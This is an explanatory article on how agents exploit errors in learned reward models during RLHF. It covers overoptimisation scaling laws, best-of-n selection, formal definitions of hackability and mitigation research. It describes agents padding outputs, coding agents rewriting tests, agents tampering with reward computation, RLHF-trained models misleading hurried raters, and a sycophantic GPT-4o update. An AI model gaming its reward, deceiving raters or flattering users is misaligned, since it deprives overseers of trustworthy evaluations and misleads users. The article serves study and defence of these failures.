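# How agents exploit errors in learned reward models, and how to design and train against it

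## What a learned reward model is and how an agent is trained on it

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output from another AI system, such as an answer or a summary, and returns a number estimating how good the output is. Developers train it on the judgements of people, or of another AI model that stands in for people. They then train the other system, the agent, to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has become a standard stage in building large language models. Because the score is an estimate, it is wrong for some outputs, and an agent trained to score highly tends to end up producing outputs that the reward model overrates.

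### Why developers learn a reward

Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A video game has a score that can serve as the reward, but most tasks do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what the formula should be. A rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

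Imitation helps only where somebody can demonstrate the behaviour, which is difficult for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Having a person judge everything the agent does would take too much time, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a small number of judgements, trained a network to predict them, and trained the agent on the predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the agent learned from the network's extrapolations for the rest. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

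The raters watched two short clips and chose the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that, at least in some domains, people could compare clips more easily than they could give them absolute scores. With text, too, it is much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

### From one comparison to a score

For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a summariser at OpenAI on Reddit posts. They started with a language model that they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries, which is called the reference policy. They drew summaries from it and from several other sources, showed them in pairs to paid labellers, and collected about 65,000 choices between them.

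In one of these pairs, the post was by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary said that she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, which covered much of the post but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed. The other said that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers had picked this pair for its difficulty, but all labels in the dataset have the same form. Each records which summary the labeller chose and gives no reason.

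To turn such choices into scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. For the wedding-dress pair, a lead of 0.29 points for the broader summary gives a probability that matches the four-to-three vote.

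The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that returns one number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Suppose the model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, so it predicts that A wins with probability 0.73. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and the parameters change slightly to widen the gap between the scores. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient, which now narrows the gap, is almost three times as large.

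The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

Each label also affects the scores of outputs that no labeller has compared. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences in features between winner and loser. If winning summaries tend to be longer, a feature that tracks length can get a positive weight, and the reward model then gives longer summaries higher scores even when the extra words add no information.

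The summariser's reward model had an error of roughly this kind. On ordinary samples, it predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did (71% agreement against 69%). Stiennon and colleagues also asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary longer, the larger reward model and human judges both preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edits made it shorter, human judges preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). The average agreement doesn't show this consistent bias towards longer summaries, which an agent can learn to exploit.

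### Training the agent on the score

With the reward model fixed, the usual training objective for the agent is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is an output, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing outputs), and π₀ is the reference policy, where training starts. The first term is the expected score. The second term penalizes the agent for moving away from π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the agent's own outputs, and β sets how strong the penalty is. If the agent has become 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write a certain summary, the logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 that summary loses 0.3 points.

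Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the agent from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where the scores are more trustworthy. The policy that maximises the objective gives each output its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. One extra point of score, whether it reflects a better summary or an error in the reward model, therefore multiplies an output's probability relative to other outputs by about 7 when β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

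In practice, developers approach this optimum with reinforcement learning. The agent writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update, then changes the agent's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable. After many thousands of rounds, the agent writes differently than it did at the start, even when the reward model is no longer present.

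Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise the same score. The reference policy writes n summaries, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. No parameters change, but every use requires generating and scoring n summaries. Best-of-n can only select from what the reference policy already writes, but it still shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

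Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both search for outputs that the reward model scores highly, and there is little evidence that selection is safer. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average score, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the reference policy.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

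The proxy reward is the score that the agent is trained to raise. The gold reward is the quality that this score stands in for, and it has to come from a trusted measure, normally careful human judgement. Because human judgement is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced it with a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and optimised agents against the proxies. They could then track both the proxy score and the gold score of every output at little cost.

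An agent exploits a reward model when it gains proxy reward through the model's errors instead of through better work. A summariser that writes longer summaries is doing this only to the extent that it earns points for length that a careful reader would not give. The labellers in the Reddit study themselves preferred somewhat longer summaries, within the limits of the task, and with length held constant they still preferred the trained summariser's output to the human-written summary about 65% of the time.

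Exploitation can therefore begin while the agent's work is still improving, when the proxy reward rises faster than the gold reward. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it similarly, as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward.

Stiennon and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by training a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Given a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, one heavily optimised summariser produced a summary that included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge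 repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summary was long and conveyed the gist, but in a style no labeller would want. The summariser used much the same phrases for posts about gymnastics and roommates.

Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that an overoptimised agent gets better at the proxy on new prompts as well as old ones. Testing the agent on held-out prompts will therefore not reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the answers.

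### Loopholes, tampering and deceived raters

Writers often use "reward hacking" for several faults that need different fixes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known loophole in a hand-written reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the points found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game counted the points correctly, but its designers had awarded them for hitting targets instead of finishing the race. Someone who reads that rule can see the gap and rewrite it. A learned reward model has no such rule to read, and it can be wrong even when developers ask raters the right question.

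*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which set out reward modelling as a research agenda, classes both of these faults as "reward gaming" and separates them from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) includes in tampering improper influence on the reward function's code, on the information that reaches it, and on the feedback that trains it, and expressly excludes gaming. For example, a summariser that pads its text is gaming the reward model, but it would be tampering if it gained access to the training server and overwrote its logged scores. A more accurate reward model helps against the padding but doesn't protect the server, which needs ordinary software security.

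Usage of the term "reward hacking" varies, however. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats tampering as one level of reward hacking, and its examples include coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. Reported rates of reward hacking are hard to compare without knowing which of these behaviours the researchers counted.

Deceiving the human raters is harder to separate from exploitation, because the reward model learns from those same raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want, such as a correct answer, from what raters approve under time pressure and from what the trained reward model predicts. If confident rhetoric sways the raters, the reward model learns to score it highly, and an agent that learns to use it raises both its proxy reward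 and its human approval. A reader who rejects the fridge summary at a glance will still accept a persuasive wrong answer. Only a judge with more time or knowledge can catch that error, so the hurried rater's verdict no longer serves as gold reward.

How often ordinary training produces this is in dispute. Wen and colleagues reported that after RLHF, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions, where the reward model was trained on general preferences, and by 14.3 points on programming problems, while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model for the reading task had never received the story. The agent's copy was cut so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, which left it little to learn except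 how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the exploitation disappeared. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how large the effect is in a competently built system. However, Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and none of the human tests, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

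Raters can also approve of the wrong thing without being deceived. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that its training included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other signals. The update did well on offline benchmarks and users in trials preferred it; only some expert testers said it felt wrong. A reward model that predicted users' ratings perfectly would have had the same fault.

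## How optimisation finds a reward model's errors and enlarges them

An agent can exploit a reward model without knowing where the model is wrong. Keeping whatever scores highly during training or selection is enough, because an output can score highly either by being good or by being overrated. Exploitation happens in three ways. Selection favours outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. Training moves the agent towards outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. A long search can also reach inputs that work like adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a neural network give badly wrong answers.

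### Selection on a noisy score

An output's proxy score is its true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent standard normal variables across outputs, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a randomly drawn output has an expected error of zero.

If we draw 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.55 on average, because the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each contributes about 1.77 to the winning score, which means half of the apparent gain is error.

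*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and that estimate is usually too high.

Selection still helps here despite the noise. Expected quality is half the score at every score, so a higher score means a better output on average, and expected quality keeps rising with n. Selecting on true quality would give 2.51 at n = 100, so the noise reduces the possible gain by about 30%. This result depends on large errors being rare. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are fairly common, the top scores can come almost entirely from error, even under a KL penalty.

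### Selection with one rare exploit

A second scorer gives the highest possible score to exploits, which make up one output in 100 and have a true quality of −2. The other outputs have standard normal quality, and the scorer ranks them correctly.

| n | Noisy scorer: winning score | Noisy scorer: true quality | Flawed scorer: chance of drawing an exploit | Flawed scorer: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
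| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

With the flawed scorer, best-of-n returns the best of n honest outputs if no exploit turns up, and returns an exploit if one does. Each extra draw improves the expected best honest output by less than the one before, but carries the same 1% risk of producing an exploit. Going from four draws to five raises the expected best honest output by 0.13 points, while the added risk lowers expected quality by about 0.03 points, which is 1% of the drop from a good output to an exploit's quality of −2. By n = 13 the gain from another draw has shrunk to the size of the expected loss, and average quality peaks at 1.22. It then falls with each extra draw, and at about n = 80 the selected output is no better on average than a single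 random one.

The usual accuracy test ranks these two scorers in the wrong order. On random pairs of outputs, the noisy scorer picks the better one 75% of the time and the flawed scorer about 98%. But heavy selection is safe with the noisy scorer and fails badly with the flawed one, because the flawed scorer's few errors are all at the top of its ranking.

Real reward models can produce the same rise and fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used an open reward model to select answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the scores of the selected answers kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, very sharp selection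 favoured overestimated scores, although very soft selection discarded useful information. How far one can optimise before the decline has to be found by experiment, and researchers have fitted curves to it.

### Training changes what the reward model has to judge

Best-of-n is limited to what the reference policy is likely to write. With reinforcement learning, outputs that the reference policy would practically never produce can become common, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The reward model then has to judge texts unlike any in its training data, and its errors can grow. These outputs are not strictly new, though, since a language model gives every possible text some positive probability.

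Suppose the quality of a summary rises by one point for every ten words up to 40 words, then falls at the same rate. The reference policy writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, and the reward model can only learn a straight line relating length to quality. The line fits these summaries perfectly. The agent, trained on the score, starts to write summaries of 60 words and then 80. At 80 words its score is four points higher than at 40, and its true quality is four points lower. The error has grown from zero to eight points without any change to the reward model.

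More labels on the same kind of summary would not help, because the fitted line would stay the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a general version of this. With unlimited data, training finds the parameters that best fit human choices on the reference policy's outputs. After the agent's first update, different parameters would typically fit best on its outputs. Standard training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training. This problem arises only when no setting of the parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, just as no straight line can reproduce the peak at 40 words.

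The distance from the reference policy usefully limits the growth in average error only when that distance is small. Wahi shows that if the errors all lie within a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M·√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence from the reference policy. At a divergence of 0.02, this limit is a tenth of M. At a divergence of 2, it is M, which is no help because errors within that range can't grow by more than M anyway. Best-of-64 already has a divergence of 3.2.

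The direction of a policy's change matters as well as its size. In another of Wahi's examples, there are three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the scorer wrongly gives the second one a full point, so the average error starts at 0.33. If the policy moves to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, its divergence from the starting policy is 0.28 and its average error falls to 0.15. Moving to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 instead raises the average error to 0.40, even though the divergence is only 0.013.

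### Inputs that work like adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are best known from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. They exist because training makes a network accurate on typical inputs but leaves its answers on most other inputs unchecked. A reward model is the same kind of network, and an agent trained on it is in effect searching for inputs that raise its score. An attacker usually computes which change to the input would raise the score fastest. The agent receives only the scores, but it receives them for a very large number of outputs, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An agent that can reason about the reward model may also find such inputs by planning.

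Wang and colleagues attribute these blind spots to compressing many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one can then receive the same score, and if the fabricated proof is easier to produce, optimisation shifts towards it.

The search need not change the agent's parameters. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automated search revised the instructions given to a language model. One revision raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's actual task was to identify defects, and its precision at that task stayed the same. The stock phrases that the overoptimised Reddit summariser used for both landlords and gymnastics may have worked similarly.

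The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for the other two. An odd phrase can score highly because it is generally unlike the training data or because it hits a narrow weak spot close to ordinary text, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. In testing, sampling the trained agent's outputs will reveal a general drift away from the training data, but a narrow weak spot can go unnoticed until an agent finds it.

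### A strict definition of a hackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a reward that optimisation could exploit. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

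J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

This condition is extremely hard to satisfy. If the set includes all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or orders every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because the expected reward of a random mixture is the weighted average of the rewards of its parts. Take three outputs with true qualities of 1, 0.3 and 0, and a proxy that scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. The proxy ranks the outputs correctly. But a policy that gives the best output 45% of the time and the worst output otherwise has a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.45. Switching to the middle output every time raises the proxy reward to 0.6 and lowers the true reward to 0.3.

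Looking only at policies with nearly optimal proxy reward, or only at almost deterministic policies, does not remove the problem. But Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Here, a proxy can safely omit rooms that together matter no more than any single room it rewards. Language models sample their outputs at random, so the result for finite sets is of little use for them.

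Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should use them to find a policy in a controlled setting and then validate that policy before deployment. They also call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. A reward counts as hackable if switching from one policy to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training would never make that switch. The definition also covers behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward that an agent is unlikely to come across, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

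*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a looser definition that is closer to what developers worry about. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but left the cars on the ramps stationary. In a language-model experiment with a gold and a proxy reward model, the base policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and a policy trained on the proxy without regularisation had 9.16.

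The definitions differ on when the problem starts. With the flawed scorer above, the rewards are hackable from the outset under the strict definition. Overoptimisation begins after n = 13, when quality first falls. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, hacking begins only at around n = 80, when quality falls below that of a single draw.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers normally judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with a small error on its training data can still lead to a policy with large regret. Regret is how much less true reward the optimised policy earns than the best available policy.

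A reward model with a small average error can still lead to a policy with the largest possible regret. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the reward model's average error on its data is at most ε, and that one worthless output makes up a share p of those data, with p no larger than ε. The reward model can give this output a score of 1 and still have an average error of only p, if it scores every other output correctly. A policy that maximises the score will then produce only the worthless output, so its regret will be the largest possible. This requires the output to be rare in the data and the optimiser to be free to concentrate on it.

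A low average error can guarantee low regret if every output makes up at least a share p of the data. If the average error is ε, no single error can exceed ε/p and the regret can't exceed 2ε/p, which is small when ε is far below p. A developer can achieve this for a robot with ten possible actions, but not for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10²³⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens, so some of them must be rarer than any error rate a developer could reach.

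Huang and colleagues prove a related limit for methods that draw outputs from a reference policy and choose among them. The limit depends on coverage, C, which measures how rarely the reference policy writes the outputs that a better policy would write. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference policy gives it once in 1,600 attempts, then C is 1,600. For any selection method, there are cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least a quarter of √C times the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error. With an error of 0.05, this minimum shortfall is 0.05 points when C is 16 and 0.5 points when C is 1,600. A reward model that is accurate enough to pick out common good answers can therefore be too inaccurate to pick out rare ones.

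An agent that acts over many steps can also collect the same error repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment with three states. The agent waits in the first state, passes through an unpleasant second state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal worth a large reward, and then returns to the start. If the goal is worth 20 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, repeating the cycle earns about 0.19 points per step. A reward model might give the second state +1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent there on its way to the goal. An agent that stays in the second state forever would then earn one proxy point per step, about five times what the cycle earns under the same proxy. Its true reward would be −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

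Reward learning tends to produce the kind of error in that example. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose based on what they expect to follow, but the reward model treats their choices as judgements of the present state alone, the model can learn to reward the means as though they were the end.

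### Errors that do no harm

Some errors have no effect on the agent. If a reward model overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n selects the same output it would have selected with the true scores. Reinforcement learning is unaffected too, even if the offset differs between prompts, because the agent only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n is also unaffected by any other distortion that preserves the ranking, such as the score of 0.6 for an output worth 0.3, although that proxy is hackable in the strict sense.

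*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which reward errors matter during policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, the push on an output is its current probability times the gap between its score and the agent's average score. An output that scores below the average gets no upward push, so it usually doesn't matter whether its score is slightly or far too low. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect, because the small probability shrinks the push. But this protection weakens as training goes on. In the paper's theorem, the threshold below which a probability counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

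Some errors help by keeping the agent from getting stuck on a mediocre answer. Suppose the agent gives a mediocre answer worth 0.6 half of the time and an excellent answer worth 1 only 1% of the time, and its average score is 0.4. Training pushes the agent towards each answer in proportion to how often it gives that answer, multiplied by how far the answer's score exceeds the average. The push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 for the excellent one. Training with perfectly accurate rewards therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer at 0.2, the average would also fall to 0.2 and the push towards that answer would disappear.

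### Four outcomes of stronger selection

For best-of-n and similar methods, Khalaf and colleagues derive what can happen to true quality as selection becomes stronger. They rank all the outputs of the reference policy by proxy score. A single draw lands on average in the middle of this ranking, the best of four at the 80th percentile, and the best of 100 at the 99th. Raising n therefore moves the selection up the ranking, and the outcome depends on how true quality changes along the way. They distinguish four regimes:

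- Monotonic improvement: quality never falls as n grows. This happens when quality rises along the whole ranking, as it does with the noisy scorer.
- Reward hacking: quality first rises and then falls, because the outputs at the very top are worse than those somewhat below them.
- Reward grokking: quality first falls and then rises, because the top outputs are excellent and those somewhat below them are poor.
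- Immediate decline: quality falls from the start.

Wahi gives the highest score to a worthless output that the reference policy produces half of the time. Because this exploit is already so common, any selection by score lowers the expected quality, from 0.31 for a single draw to 0.18 for the higher-scoring of two and 0.05 for the highest-scoring of four.

Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the reward model's ranking, but it isn't true in general. If outputs are worth 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of that ranking and above the 99.9th, and worth 0 everywhere else, expected quality rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 4, falls to 0.07 at n = 30, and rises again to 0.99 at n = 5,000. A developer who has seen quality peak once therefore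 can't be sure that a larger n won't give better results, or that a later recovery will last.

The regimes also appear in experiments. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true score among the top-scoring ones. When they reversed only the top 5%, best-of-n did clearly worse from about n = 50 onwards than a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring outputs. The softer rule achieved about 10% more true reward. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In several of these runs, quality rose and then fell. When the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, ignoring the small model's scores and using the reference policy unchanged worked best.

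## Measuring how much optimisation a reward model withstands

To find a reward model's limit directly, a developer can optimise against the model by increasing amounts and score the results with a more trustworthy measure. The limit is the point at which the trusted score starts to fall. It depends on the agent, the optimiser and the task as well as the reward model, so a developer can't look it up for a reward model alone. Accuracy on a fixed set of labelled comparisons is much easier to measure, but it only helps to predict the limit.

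### The synthetic test of 2022

Gao and colleagues ran the test with models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and several studies from 2026 use versions of their design. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled every pair without noise. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the 100,000 labels and validated them on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter agent against each proxy with both best-of-n and PPO. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores so that one point equals one standard deviation.

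The gold reward turned out to follow a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains diminish. Gao and colleagues interpret a as reflecting how much of the optimisation selects for noise, and b as mostly reflecting outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

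The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when the experiment was later run up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. No satisfactory formula was found for the proxy reward.

### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Best-of-n reaches this divergence when n is about 1,400.

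| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Best-of-100 achieves 94% of the possible gain with a fourteenth of the samples needed to reach the peak, and at n = 60,000 the gain is only 0.09 points below its maximum. The gain would disappear at d = 5, which needs about 200 billion samples. With a reward model like this one, the number of samples required would stop a developer long before overoptimisation did much harm. A test that stopped at n = 100 would show only the curve's rise.

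For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward peaks at b·exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.8. Small changes in b shift the peak a lot because b is inside the exponential. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gold reward there to 3.1.

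Larger reward models had smaller values of b with both methods. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of reward model, so their formula implies that size matters little under light optimisation and much more under heavy optimisation.

More data helped too, although the coefficients changed less regularly with it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve gold reward, but training on four times as many different comparisons did. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand about the same amount of optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

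### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimisers

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the policy the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A divergence of 6 nats can therefore be close to the limit for best-of-n but early in training for reinforcement learning.

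Some of the divergence may also be unrelated to reward. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with a harmless phrase, and the trained agent opens all of them that way but otherwise writes as before. The agent's divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, more than that of best-of-100. If neither scorer's output depends on the phrase, both scores stay the same.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence still gives clean curves for a given optimiser. They report that a KL penalty worked like stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

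### Whether stronger agents exploit more

Gao and colleagues compared agents of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one exploited the reward model's errors hardly any sooner. It started from better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a much stronger effect with hand-written rewards. They built nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments and varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases, optimising the faulty reward led to a low true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

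One of the four was a traffic simulation in which, as in the one described earlier, blocking the on-ramp raised the average speed but lengthened journeys. Cars controlled by small networks still merged, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Only cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp, so a developer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning. Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have helped in most of the environments either, because it was usually positive even where exploitation occurred.

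A stronger agent sometimes does better, though. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting little, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

The two studies differ in setup as well as results. The language models varied in size by only a factor of five, a narrow range in which to look for a threshold, and they already wrote sensible answers before this training began. A hand-written reward can also contain a loophole that only a skilled agent can exploit, such as holding back its own car to speed up all the others. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once agents can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not do.

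In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained agents to write stories, using language models as judges to pick the better story in each pair. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, agents of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. The 4-billion agent peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion agent at around step 130, although the 8-billion agent's peak was the highest of the four. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the 8-billion agent kept improving until about step 450.

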